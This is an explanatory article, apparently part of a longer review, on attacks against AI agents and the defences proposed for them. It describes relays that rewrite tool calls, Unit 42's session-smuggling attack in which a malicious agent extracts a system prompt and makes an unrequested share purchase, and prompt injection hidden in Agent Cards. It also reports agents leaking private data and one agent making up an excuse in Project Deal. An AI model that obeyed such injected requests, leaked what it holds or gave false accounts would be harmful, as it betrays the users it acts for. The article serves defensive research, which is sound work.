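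Results were starker on APPS, a set of programming exercises, where the relay planted its weakness in 72.6% of all tasks and in 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests. Public tests check whether a program does its job, so a program with a security weakness can still pass them. Luo and colleagues call this outcome "False-Green Verification", after the green tick developers see when tests pass.

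Agents that do office work, banking and travel booking were vulnerable too. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such tasks, the altered answers achieved the attacker's goal in 72.5% of cases. The agent still completed the user's own task in 50.3% of cases, compared with 11.4% under ordinary prompt injection. A user whose task is completed has less reason to check for unwanted actions. On another benchmark, the relay redirected agents in 89.1% of tasks, against 42.6% for prompt injection. This comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because prompt injection has to trick the model, while the relay alters the model's answers directly.

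The team used only the 12 of 18 Django bugs where such an edit was feasible, and the headline rates come from single runs. The experiments measure what a hostile relay could do, not how often relays do it. The models are now several months old, but a better model would not solve the problem, because the relay changes the output after the model has finished.

Defences on the user's side did poorly because they look for suspicious content, and the substituted instructions looked normal. The best content filter caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes. CaMeL, a much stricter design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 74.6% to about 15%. But agents using it completed only 37.9% of their tasks, compared with 87.2% normally, and attack success rose to 50.1% once the relay adapted.

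Liu and colleagues had better results with a simple rule that blocks downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages. In their laboratory tests, it stopped every basic attack and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew about the rule got past it every time. Like a payment limit, the rule is still worth having, but it cannot show whether the model wrote the command.

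### Signed answers

Only the company running the model knows what the model wrote, so a reliable check has to start there. In *end-to-end integrity*, the company signs the answer before sending it, and the assistant verifies the signature before acting on the answer. The relay can still read and forward the answer but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. Email has a comparable system called DKIM, in which the sender's mail system signs a message so that the recipient's mail system can detect changes made in transit.

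Signing the answer exactly as sent would cause false alarms, because honest relays often rearrange its fields or change its spacing. The design that Luo and colleagues propose, sign-c, therefore signs a compact record of the parts that determine what the agent will do:

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn within it, *q* is the request, and *c* is the set of tool calls in the answer. The function κ puts each into a standard form, so harmless reformatting doesn't change the record. H is a hash, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. A small program running alongside the assistant computes its own record in the same way, from the request the assistant sent and the tool calls it received. If this record does not match the signed one, the program discards the answer.

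If a relay changed the account number in Maya's payment to the plumber, the fingerprint of the tool calls would no longer match. If it instead replayed a signed payment from an earlier conversation, the session and turn would be wrong, so the check would fail. The relay could also remove the signature, so the checking program has to know beforehand that this provider signs its answers. The program gets that information, and the provider's public key, directly from the provider or with its own installation files. The relay could then only withhold the answer, which Maya would notice.

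In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered answer and none of 694 genuine ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to a typical response time of nearly 18 seconds. However, the genuine answers had undergone only simple reformatting. The tests did not cover translation between providers' formats, which some relays perform, so the false-alarm rate in everyday use could be higher.

For the system to work, the provider would have to sign its answers and publish a key, and the maker of the assistant would have to check the signatures, although users could install the checking program themselves. The relay wouldn't have to agree to anything, only pass the signature on. A single provider could therefore adopt the system alone and protect its own customers immediately.

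No major provider had shipped signing when Liu and colleagues published their study in April 2026, and the commentary, rewritten in October, still says providers have yet to ship it. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Providers may see little benefit in making it safer to buy their models from unofficial resellers, but signing would also benefit customers of legitimate relays. Luo and colleagues have sent their findings and a proposed fix to affected companies, including Anthropic.

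*AEX* (2026) also adds signed evidence to existing APIs, linking each request to its answer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the relay inside a sealed area of a processor, which the assistant can verify before it sends anything. This would also keep prompts private from the relay's operator, whereas a signature alone doesn't prevent the theft of credentials. But the sealed relay requires the operator to cooperate, and a dishonest operator has no reason to do so.

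Signed tool calls would also leave some of Maya's conversation unprotected. The signature in sign-c does not cover ordinary prose, so if Maya asked for the plumber's account number, a relay could still show her a false one, which she would then type into her banking app herself. And if an instruction hidden in an invoice caused the model to pay a stranger, the provider would still put a valid signature on that tool call.

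## When one company's agent talks to another's

Signed answers would protect an assistant from a relay that rewrites them, but not from a business whose own agent is dishonest, such as one that asks for more than it needs. This matters more as companies put agents on both sides of a conversation. Suppose Maya's plumber works for a firm whose agent handles bookings, and Maya asks her assistant to arrange the second visit after all. The two agents come from different makers, and neither side wants to reveal how its agent works. The agents still need a common way to find each other, log in and keep track of the job.

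Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between different companies' agents. Google introduced it in April 2025 and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A year later, more than 150 organisations supported it and some companies were using it in production, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted A2A since August 2026, mentions financial services and supply chains among the protocol's uses.

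### How two agents connect

The plumbing firm publishes an *Agent Card*, a short file at a standard address on its website. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), lists the card's contents: who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Maya's assistant can fetch the card if it has the firm's web address. Otherwise it needs a catalogue of agents, and A2A has no standard one.

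The assistant then logs in using a method the card specifies, such as an access token, and sends its request. For a simple question, such as whether the firm works on Saturdays, the firm's agent can send a single reply. For a longer job, it opens a *task*, which has its own number and a status such as "working", "completed" or "failed". The task pauses when the firm's agent needs more information or a permission, and resumes once Maya's assistant responds. The protocol does not limit how often this happens.

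A *context ID* links the messages and tasks that belong together. Maya's assistant can include this ID next week when it asks to move the appointment, so it doesn't have to explain the leak again.

Each side sees little of the other. Maya's assistant receives the card, the task's status and the results, but it cannot see which model the firm's agent runs on, what tools and memory it has, or whether it has passed the job to someone else. The firm's agent cannot look into Maya's inbox, though it can ask what is there. This secrecy lets competitors cooperate without revealing how their systems work. But Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak* that it also prevents a customer's agent from checking what the other agent does with the data it receives. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) concludes that companies using A2A in production will need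 fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

### What the protocol leaves open

A firm can sign its Agent Card, although A2A does not require it. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) presents signed cards as a way of verifying identity and ensuring trust. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare more cautiously says that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the customer still has to decide whether the organisation behind the key deserves the job. The firm also writes its own list of skills, so a fraudster could validly sign a card full of false claims, just as a fake copy of an online shop can have a valid certificate.

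The card is also text that a language model reads, so it can carry a prompt injection before the two agents exchange any messages. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) distinguishes ten ways of manipulating a card and proposes a check that runs before first contact.

Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses that remain even when everyone obeys all of A2A's rules and turns on every optional safeguard. They used language models to convert the specification into a formal map of 37 states and 76 transitions, searched it for harmful paths, and reviewed the results by hand. Eleven weaknesses survived the review and four proved to be false alarms. The researchers consider two of the eleven the most severe:

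- A2A ties each task to the customer who opened it, but it has no such rule for the conversation's memory. One customer's agent could therefore receive answers shaped by another customer's confidential exchange.
- When a job passes along a chain of agents, each agent can verify only the one immediately before it. A request for permission can then travel back to Maya with no reliable sign of who is asking.

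These gaps are in the specification, but a careful developer can close some of them in a particular product. A developer can easily fix the memory gap by giving each conversation an owner and turning away anyone the owner has not admitted. The chain is harder to fix because every agent in it would have to pass on a signed record of where the request began. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), which tested such chains, also recommends delegation with a verifiable origin and explicit limits on the authority that agents pass on. Lotfi and colleagues reported both problems to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes.

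### Agent session smuggling

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls *agent session smuggling*, a form of prompt injection spread over a conversation. Once a dishonest agent has a proper connection, it slips extra requests into a continuing exchange, between the customer's question and its own answer.

Both demonstrations targeted a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares. It passed requests for market news to a research assistant, which Unit 42 had set up to be dishonest. In one demonstration, the financial assistant disclosed the user's earlier conversation, its own instructions and a list of its tools. In the other, it bought 10 shares the user had not asked for. The user received the expected news summary each time. Unit 42 could watch the extra exchanges on a developer's screen, but an ordinary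 chat window would probably have shown only the final answer.

The usual checks would have found little wrong. The research assistant was the agent it claimed to be, and nobody had altered its messages. The financial assistant had access to a share-buying tool, so a check of its general permissions would have passed. But the user wanted news and did not intend to buy shares. Unit 42 therefore found no flaw in A2A itself, and thinks any protocol that retains earlier messages could have the same problem.

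Two staged successes prove that the attack is possible, but they don't give a success rate. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use it in a real attack. Cruder manipulation between agents has occurred in public on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The 2026 revision of *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents there received instructions to delete their own accounts and reveal access keys. These reports are better evidence of attempts than of how many agents complied.

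Unit 42 recommends four defences. It considers the most effective to be asking the user to approve sensitive actions through a channel the language model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. This would probably have stopped the share purchase. It would have done less to prevent the conversation from leaking, since few people would be willing to approve every sentence their assistant sends.

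Software can also compare each incoming request with the original task and end the session if the requests are no longer related to it. This might have prevented the leak, because a question about the assistant's tools has nothing to do with market news, but it is a weaker defence against requests that stay close to the topic. Unit 42 also suggests showing users what their agent is doing in real time, but this helps only users who watch, and people often delegate a job to avoid having to watch it.

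The last recommendation is for agents to present signed cards before a session starts, which would expose an impostor. Unit 42 acknowledges that this would not stop a trusted agent that has turned against its customers.

### Why a conversation gives more openings than a document

A dishonest agent can read each of the assistant's replies and adjust its next message, whereas a deceptive invoice is fixed before the assistant opens it. The agent can also use what it has learned. Unit 42's share-purchase demonstration, for example, assumed that the attacker already had a list of the victim's tools, which the other demonstration had shown how to obtain.

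Conversations are also a problem for strict defences such as CaMeL, which set the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this approach fails when two agents have to plan something together. A travel agent needs to ask about dates, budgets and allergies, and the assistant has to act on the travel agent's replies. Each question may be reasonable even if the answers together reveal far more than the booking needs.

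Developers also often design agents to trust the agents they work with, according to research cited by Unit 42. All of this plausibly makes a conversation more dangerous than a document, but the demonstrations did not include the same attack in both forms, so they do not show how much more.

### ConVerse: 864 attacks on personal assistants

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) measured how often such attacks succeed. In this benchmark, an assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package with the help of a service provider's agent. The benchmark has 12 fictional users, four per domain, with emails, medical histories, bank records and calendars. The assistant can read all of these, send emails and cancel appointments.

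The provider's agent does its normal job while pursuing a hidden aim. In 611 attacks, it seeks private information. In the other 253, classed as security attacks in the benchmark, it tries to sell the user unwanted extras, cancel existing plans or have the assistant send damaging emails. In one of these, a house-hunter asks the assistant to schedule viewings around a fertility appointment, and the attack succeeds if the assistant cancels the appointment.

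The privacy test is stricter than a simple ban on sharing. Some facts are irrelevant to the task and should stay private. Others, such as the dates of past trips, are related to the task but unnecessary. Still others are useful, but only in general terms. An estate agent may need to know that a couple wants a guest room, but not whose parents visit, how often, or from which city.

The benchmark tested seven models on the travel tasks:

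| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed during privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

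Gomaa and colleagues see a fundamental tension in these results because the models that personalise plans best also leak the most. This is plausible, since an assistant that shares more can get a better-fitting offer. But the evidence is weak, with a correlation of about 0.7 between leakage and completed plans across only seven models. The tension is also much less apparent in the security attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted nearly all of them and still completed almost the whole plan.

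Stronger models may also have leaked more because they faced stronger attackers. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who report the same baseline figures for four of the models, explain that each model played both the assistant and the provider's agent. GPT-5 therefore faced a GPT-5 attacker, which may account for some of its 88.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash faced a weaker one.

The leaks also vary in seriousness. Telling a travel agent that the user likes "rock climbing and scuba diving" counts as a failure if the reference answer was "high-risk adventure activities", though many travellers would not mind sharing the extra detail. Leaks of irrelevant facts are harder to excuse, and Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed such facts in 58% of such attacks in insurance and 72% in real estate.

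A language model, GPT-5, judged success, but it only had to match transcripts against prepared answers. A human check of 120 verdicts found two errors. The larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to real use, because the users and their data were artificial, no person was there to step in, and the assistants could not check the provider's statements against any trusted source. Newer models have since replaced all seven. Gomaa and colleagues knew of no deployed system that resembled their set-up when they wrote.

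Instructing the assistant to first consider whether each disclosure was necessary reduced leakage from 67% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 28% to 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Filters between agents

Abdelnabi and colleagues, who include two of ConVerse's creators, place a filter on each side of the assistant rather than rely on it to be careful. They call the filters firewalls, after the programs that control traffic between a private network and the internet.

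One filter handles incoming messages. A language model converts each message from the provider's agent into a fixed form with fields such as price per night, star rating and cancellation policy. Ordinary software then checks every field, discards whatever doesn't fit, and replaces free text such as hotel names with labels like "hotel_3", so a command hidden in a name can't get through. Flattery, false urgency and hidden instructions have no field on the form, so they never reach the assistant. The language model may be fooled, but its output still has to pass the software check.

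The other filter makes the user's own records less precise before the assistant sees them. It replaces a home address with "the Paris area" and an exact age with "adult". This filter never reads the provider's messages, so the provider cannot use them to make it release more precise data.

Language models wrote the rules for both filters from sample conversations with two of the four users in each domain. Across all three domains, the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 fell from 84.7% to 10.2%, and that of security attacks fell from 60.4% to 3.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked in 16.8% of privacy attacks, down from 72.9%. The filters protected travellers whose conversations had not been used to write the rules almost as well as those whose conversations had.

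The assistants remained useful with the filters. GPT-5's travel plans scored slightly higher than without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were slightly less complete, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the leakage in ConVerse was therefore not needed to produce a good plan. A cruder filter, which either passes each fact in full or blocks it, let 67.3% of privacy attacks on GPT-5 succeed, compared with 5.5% for the two firewalls. This comparison somewhat overstates the firewalls' advantage, because it used only the two travellers whose conversations the rules were drawn from.

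The filters do not check whether an offer is true or suits the user. A provider can enter a fictitious price in the price field, and the software will accept it because it is a plausible number. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that the filter may make such a lie more convincing by removing pushy language that could have aroused suspicion. About three-quarters of the remaining security failures involved steering the user towards something unsuitable, mostly genuine insurance products that the user did not need. Studies of delegated bargaining address the separate question of whether an assistant can get its user a good deal.

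The design also needs a subject with a predictable vocabulary, such as travel or insurance, so it doesn't suit open-ended collaboration. Even for Maya's booking, the form would need a field for conditions. Otherwise "Tuesday, if the part arrives" could reach her assistant as "Tuesday". Assistants already sometimes drop such conditions when they reword messages. Several vague facts, such as a region, a rare allergy and a family's size, can also identify a person when combined.

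### Verifiable identity across organisations

While filters work on what an agent says, identity schemes try to establish which agent is speaking and who is responsible for it. *AIP* (2026), one of several recent proposals, links a long-lived agent to its company's web domain and uses a temporary agent's public key as its name. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) adds checks on how the agent is set up.

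In ATI, each organisation runs its own certificate authority, a service that issues certificates identifying its agents. The organisations accept one another's certificates, so they don't need a central authority. When a request arrives, software outside the language model checks that the sender signed it and that the certificate is current and names the right organisation. It then checks whether the sending agent is using the model, tools and standing instructions that its owner has approved. Further rules apply each time an agent reads or writes data, and a signed log records every action that the system allows.

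Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five models. The share of attacks that failed rose from 43% to 84%. On the 11 attacks that they tested in the same way throughout, it rose from 40% to 80%. The checks added less than a fifth of a millisecond to each request. Results were best where an outsider, or someone who had tampered with an agent, had to pass a specific check:

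| Attack | Stopped before the relevant check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 56% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Compromised partner, after others revoke its certificate | 37% | 93% |
| Someone secretly swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |

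Without the checks, the outcome depended largely on whether the model refused, so the same attack could fail against one model and succeed against another. A fixed rule is much more dependable than a model's refusal. But the simulation ran inside a single program, so the signatures never crossed a real network. ATI also checked an agent's set-up only when a request first arrived, and agents further down the chain did not repeat that check.

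None of these checks can establish that an agent is honest. The sender's organisation decides which model and instructions to approve, so it can write dishonest instructions and approve them. Unit 42's research assistant could have passed these checks with a genuine certificate and the instructions its owner intended. Nguyen and Husain also state that their check of an agent's set-up does not defend against instructions hidden in a request's data.

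ATI's rules on individual actions could limit the damage, for example by blocking repeated transactions or bulk reading of records, but a single purchase of 10 shares might not break any of them. Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent parties vouch for the skills on an Agent Card, which would make it harder for an unqualified agent to win sensitive work. They note that this would not cover how the agent behaves once it has the job.

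Verifying an agent's identity is still worthwhile because it makes a dishonest agent traceable. If Maya's assistant keeps a signed record of its dealings with the plumbing firm, she can show whose agent misled it, and other organisations can stop accepting that firm's certificates. But somebody has to notice the deception first. In Unit 42's demonstrations, the user received the news summary they had asked for, so they had little reason to suspect a problem.

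## Agents that bargain for people

Unit 42 set up its research assistant to deceive. But even when the other side is honest and every message arrives unaltered, an assistant can cost its user money by revealing too much, misremembering the terms or conceding too easily.

Suppose Maya wants a used bicycle and would pay up to $120, while the seller would accept $80. Neither knows the other's limit. Any price between the two leaves both of them better off, and the price decides how they share the $40 difference, which economists call the *surplus*:

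Maya's share = (120 − price) / (120 − 80)

| What Maya's assistant reveals | Price | Maya gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her limit, and the two sides meet in the middle | $100 | $20 | $20 |
| That she would pay up to $120, and the seller holds out for it | $120 | $0 | $40 |

The disclosure costs Maya $20, but a spending limit would not block the purchase because she pays no more than she had allowed. The seller has not cheated her, since a seller doesn't have to accept less than a buyer has offered.

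### A benchmark of loyalty

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, priced such disclosures with a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. It turns five duties from the law of agency into checks that software can run on the record of a negotiation:

- Loyalty: the agent never accepts terms worse than the principal's limit.
- Obedience: it asks before going beyond the authority it has.
- Confidentiality: it does not reveal the limit, sensitive facts such as a diagnosis, or weaknesses such as a deadline.
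- Candour: it makes no false claims. The published figures cover only whether it reports offers correctly to its principal.
- Diligence: it takes the matter further when a company refuses to move.

An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome without breaching any of the first three duties. In the 10% of scenarios where no acceptable deal exists, the right outcome is to walk away.

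The benchmark has 252 situations, including refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each occurs under seven tactics, making 1,764 scenarios. Liu used 1,435 for the final test. The other side's bargaining follows a fixed script. It opens with a poor offer, concedes part of the remaining gap each time the agent refuses, and becomes more generous if the agent produces relevant evidence, such as a receipt. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the script offers exactly that amount and does not move from it. The principal is also scripted and answers whenever the agent asks for approval.

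Because the script always reacts the same way, Liu could replay a negotiation with one sentence added and measure its effect. A simple program that followed careful rules won an average of 0.70 of the available surplus, which would mean a price of $92 in Maya's case. When Liu added a sentence stating the limit, the program's share fell to zero.

Liu then tested 17 language models. The table shows six of them and the rule-following program.

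| Agent | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Average share of surplus | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following program | 92% | 82% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 0.32 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 0.16 | 33% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 70% | 0.16 | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 0.12 | 18% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 23% | 53% | 0.11 | 37% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | −0.01 | 80% |

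All but one of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one negotiation, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165 and, to apply pressure, added that she would file a complaint if they could not agree on at least $145. But the threat also revealed how little the company needed to pay. The company's side then offered $145, and the agent accepted.

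Keeping the limit secret was not enough to get a good price. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model, revealed the limit in only 2% of negotiations and closed as many deals as the rule-following program, but won less than half as much of the surplus. Ordinary weak bargaining probably explains most of that gap.

A completed deal is also poor evidence that an agent served its principal well. Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved a breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. In 29% of those, the principal still got terms better than their limit, so someone who looked only at the price might have been satisfied.

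The other side's false deadlines and invented company rules made almost no difference, but its use of prompt injection raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. Very low opening offers and stonewalling, which people also use on one another, reduced faithful success by 7 and 9 points, respectively.

Liu ran open-weight models with their reasoning switched off or set low, so these results should not be taken as failure rates for the leading commercial assistants. Larger models tended to do better within a family, but the trend was not statistically significant. The script is also a harsher opponent than today's models, which Liu notes often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. However, the software missed limits that an agent revealed in paraphrase or through its pattern of offers.

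### Losing track of what was agreed

In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements agents reached afterwards, 13% met the old limit but not the new one, even though the agents had received the new instruction.

Two agents can also misunderstand each other. Suppose the seller's agent offers the bicycle for $95 with lights or $90 without. Maya's agent asks whether Saturday works, the seller's agent says yes, and Maya's agent replies, "Agreed, $90." If Maya's agent still treats the lights as included, the two agents will report different deals. They can prevent this by *grounding*, which means keeping a shared, correct record of what both sides have said and agreed. People do this constantly, by repeating a price back or asking, "With the lights?"

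Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested grounding with a game. Two agents draw on a common supply of materials, and each has private projects that earn points. A project might need three units of wood and two of stone, and earn 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither earns anything in that round. Each game lasts four rounds.

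Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in every combination of partners. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model had solved alone, on the first try, when it could see everything, so poor results had to come from the interaction and not the arithmetic.

The agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% where their goals conflicted most and 6.9% where both could have everything they wanted. In the high-conflict games, pairs that could exchange messages earned 63.2% of the best possible total, compared with 18.0% for pairs that could not. Even with fully compatible goals, pairs that could exchange messages earned only 87.2%.

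Yao and colleagues identify four causes. Some agents had no shared history with their partner, and some stuck to an early proposal after a better one became available. Others split things equally when an unequal division would have earned more in total. Some lost track of which project or commitment an earlier message referred to, as Maya's agent did with the lights.

Giving agents more memory does not fully solve the problem. In the fully compatible games, Qwen agents that remembered earlier rounds repeated a mediocre plan in 31 of the 51 rounds where they could have improved, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's memory had been erased. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a record of past agreements can also lead agents to repeat a bad one.

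Pairs of different models did better than might be expected. In the high-conflict games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the highest possible total, more than either model earned when paired with a copy of itself. That is encouraging because the two sides in real markets will often use agents from different companies. Most pairs also recovered from their mistakes, and 81.7% of games included at least one round with the best possible result. But a one-off purchase has no later round in which to correct a mistake, so Maya would only learn about the lights when she collected the bicycle.

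### Project Deal: agents trading real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods and real money. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Each agent had $100 to spend.

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, an office messaging service. They closed deals without consulting anyone, which Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

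The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People rated individual deals about 4 on average, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic had also run three other versions of the market to compare models. In two of the four versions, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

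People represented by Opus, the stronger model, got better terms and completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. The averages may overstate the advantage somewhat, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising trades.

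People barely noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey might have missed a modest preference. But participants were comparing their results from all four markets. An ordinary customer couldn't do that, so a weak agent would be even harder to detect outside an experiment.

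Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or for how much. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more, but mainly because they started with higher asking prices.

One buyer's agent said it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. Under Liu's script, the price would then have been $100. Instead, the seller's agent asked for $75 for a folding bicycle and accepted $65. This is only one case, but it fits Liu's remark that current models often fail to exploit what they learn. Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive, and the traders were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods. A company's sales agent would have more reason to use the information.

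### What a short interview leaves out

One Project Deal participant came to collect a snowboard and found it was the same model as one they already owned. The agent had worked out the person's taste very well, but did not know that they had no use for a second board. Another agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with its principal's dog, apologised for a late reply and made up the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new home.

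Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) later measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then traded books on each person's behalf. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with their agent's. The person and the agent agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time.

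Anthropic considers this result surprisingly good for such a brief chat, though it is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Even an agent that bargains skilfully can misrepresent someone if it is wrong about what that person prefers.

When Anthropic re-ran the trades with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. Agents told to be tough had a slight advantage, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents took a book their principal liked less so that everyone would get one. That suited an office book swap, where the aim was for everyone to get something they would enjoy, but few people selling a car would want their agent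 to be so generous.

An agent can also fail its principal by choosing too quickly whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors through those businesses' own agents. Leading models came close to the best possible results, but only when the search system worked ideally. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may have less of this bias. If Maya's agent behaved this way, it might negotiate well with the first seller to reply but never hear from a cheaper one.

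### Checking messages against fixed rules

The A2A protocol carries offers between agents without checking whether they make sense. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose that agents send offers in a fixed format to a program that would check each one against the rules of the negotiation before passing it to the other agent.

In two-sided bargaining, the program checks messages against four rules. Each message must carry the next turn number. The two sides' shares of an item cannot add up to more than the whole. The deadline cannot change once talks have begun. An agent cannot worsen its own position twice in a row without giving a reason. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, the program forwards it with a warning.

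One such warning applies to any offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one. The warning might catch a confused agent, but it also flags every ordinary concession. If Maya's agent raises its bid from $85 to $90, the program cannot distinguish a sensible compromise from a blunder.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the idea on a task with 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent gets two points for each unit of A and one for each unit of B, and the other gets one for A and two for B. Splitting both goods equally looks fair and gives each agent 150 points, or 300 in total. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, they get 200 points each, or 400 in total.

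Two small Llama models negotiated 30 times under each condition. The table shows what share of the 400 points they achieved, on average, when they reached a deal.

| Model | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

The checks added little to the average. For Llama 4 Scout, the fixed format alone accounted for the improvement. Albayaydh and Zhao put more weight on consistency, because results varied less between negotiations when the checks were on. A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts, perhaps partly because of how the researchers set it up. So far, the evidence for rule-checked bargaining is limited to small models and simple deals between two parties.

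The points total also doesn't measure loyalty. In Maya's purchase, the two sides gain a total of $40 whether she pays $81 or $120, so an agent that gave away her entire share would still get a perfect score for efficiency.

Albayaydh and Zhao similarly found that a correct auction outcome can hide bidding mistakes. The bids were secret, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under these rules, a bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. With each model, the bidder who valued the item most won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout always bid its true value of 90, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. A bid of 100 is valid, and it did no harm here because the next bidder valued the item at 65. Against a rival bid of 95, it would have made the principal pay 95 for an item worth 90.

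A different kind of check can run on Maya's own side, comparing each commitment with the limits she has set. Liu tried such a guard on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. It prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but the agent still revealed secrets because the guard did not read its messages. Better instructions did not improve loyalty much. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. A more elaborate set-up from another benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations in which the agent closed a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

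The two kinds of check would catch different mistakes by Maya's agent:

| What the agent does | Check on the rules of the negotiation | Check on Maya's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an offer after the deadline | Catches it | Misses it |
| Agrees to pay $130 | Misses it | Catches it |
| Mentions in passing that she would pay $120 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Pays $118 to a seller who would have taken $90 | Misses it | Misses it |
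| Pays $95 for a bicycle that is too small for her | Misses it | Misses it |

A filter on outgoing text, like the ones Abdelnabi and colleagues placed between agents, could stop some disclosures. Maya could also tell her agent less. If she gave it a limit of $100 and asked it to check with her before going higher, it could not reveal the $120. Even if a seller learned of the $100 and held out for it, she would still gain $20. But she would have to answer more questions from her agent.

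### Deals that break no rule

Software can detect a $130 payment with certainty because it breaks a rule that Maya set. Maya would also have refused the small bicycle at $95, even though the agent had the authority to buy it, the purchase broke none of her rules, the seller described the bicycle honestly, and the price was good. The second snowboard was the same kind of purchase, as was any book that a cooperative agent accepted against its principal's taste. A longer list of rules would help only with the objections Maya thought of beforehand.

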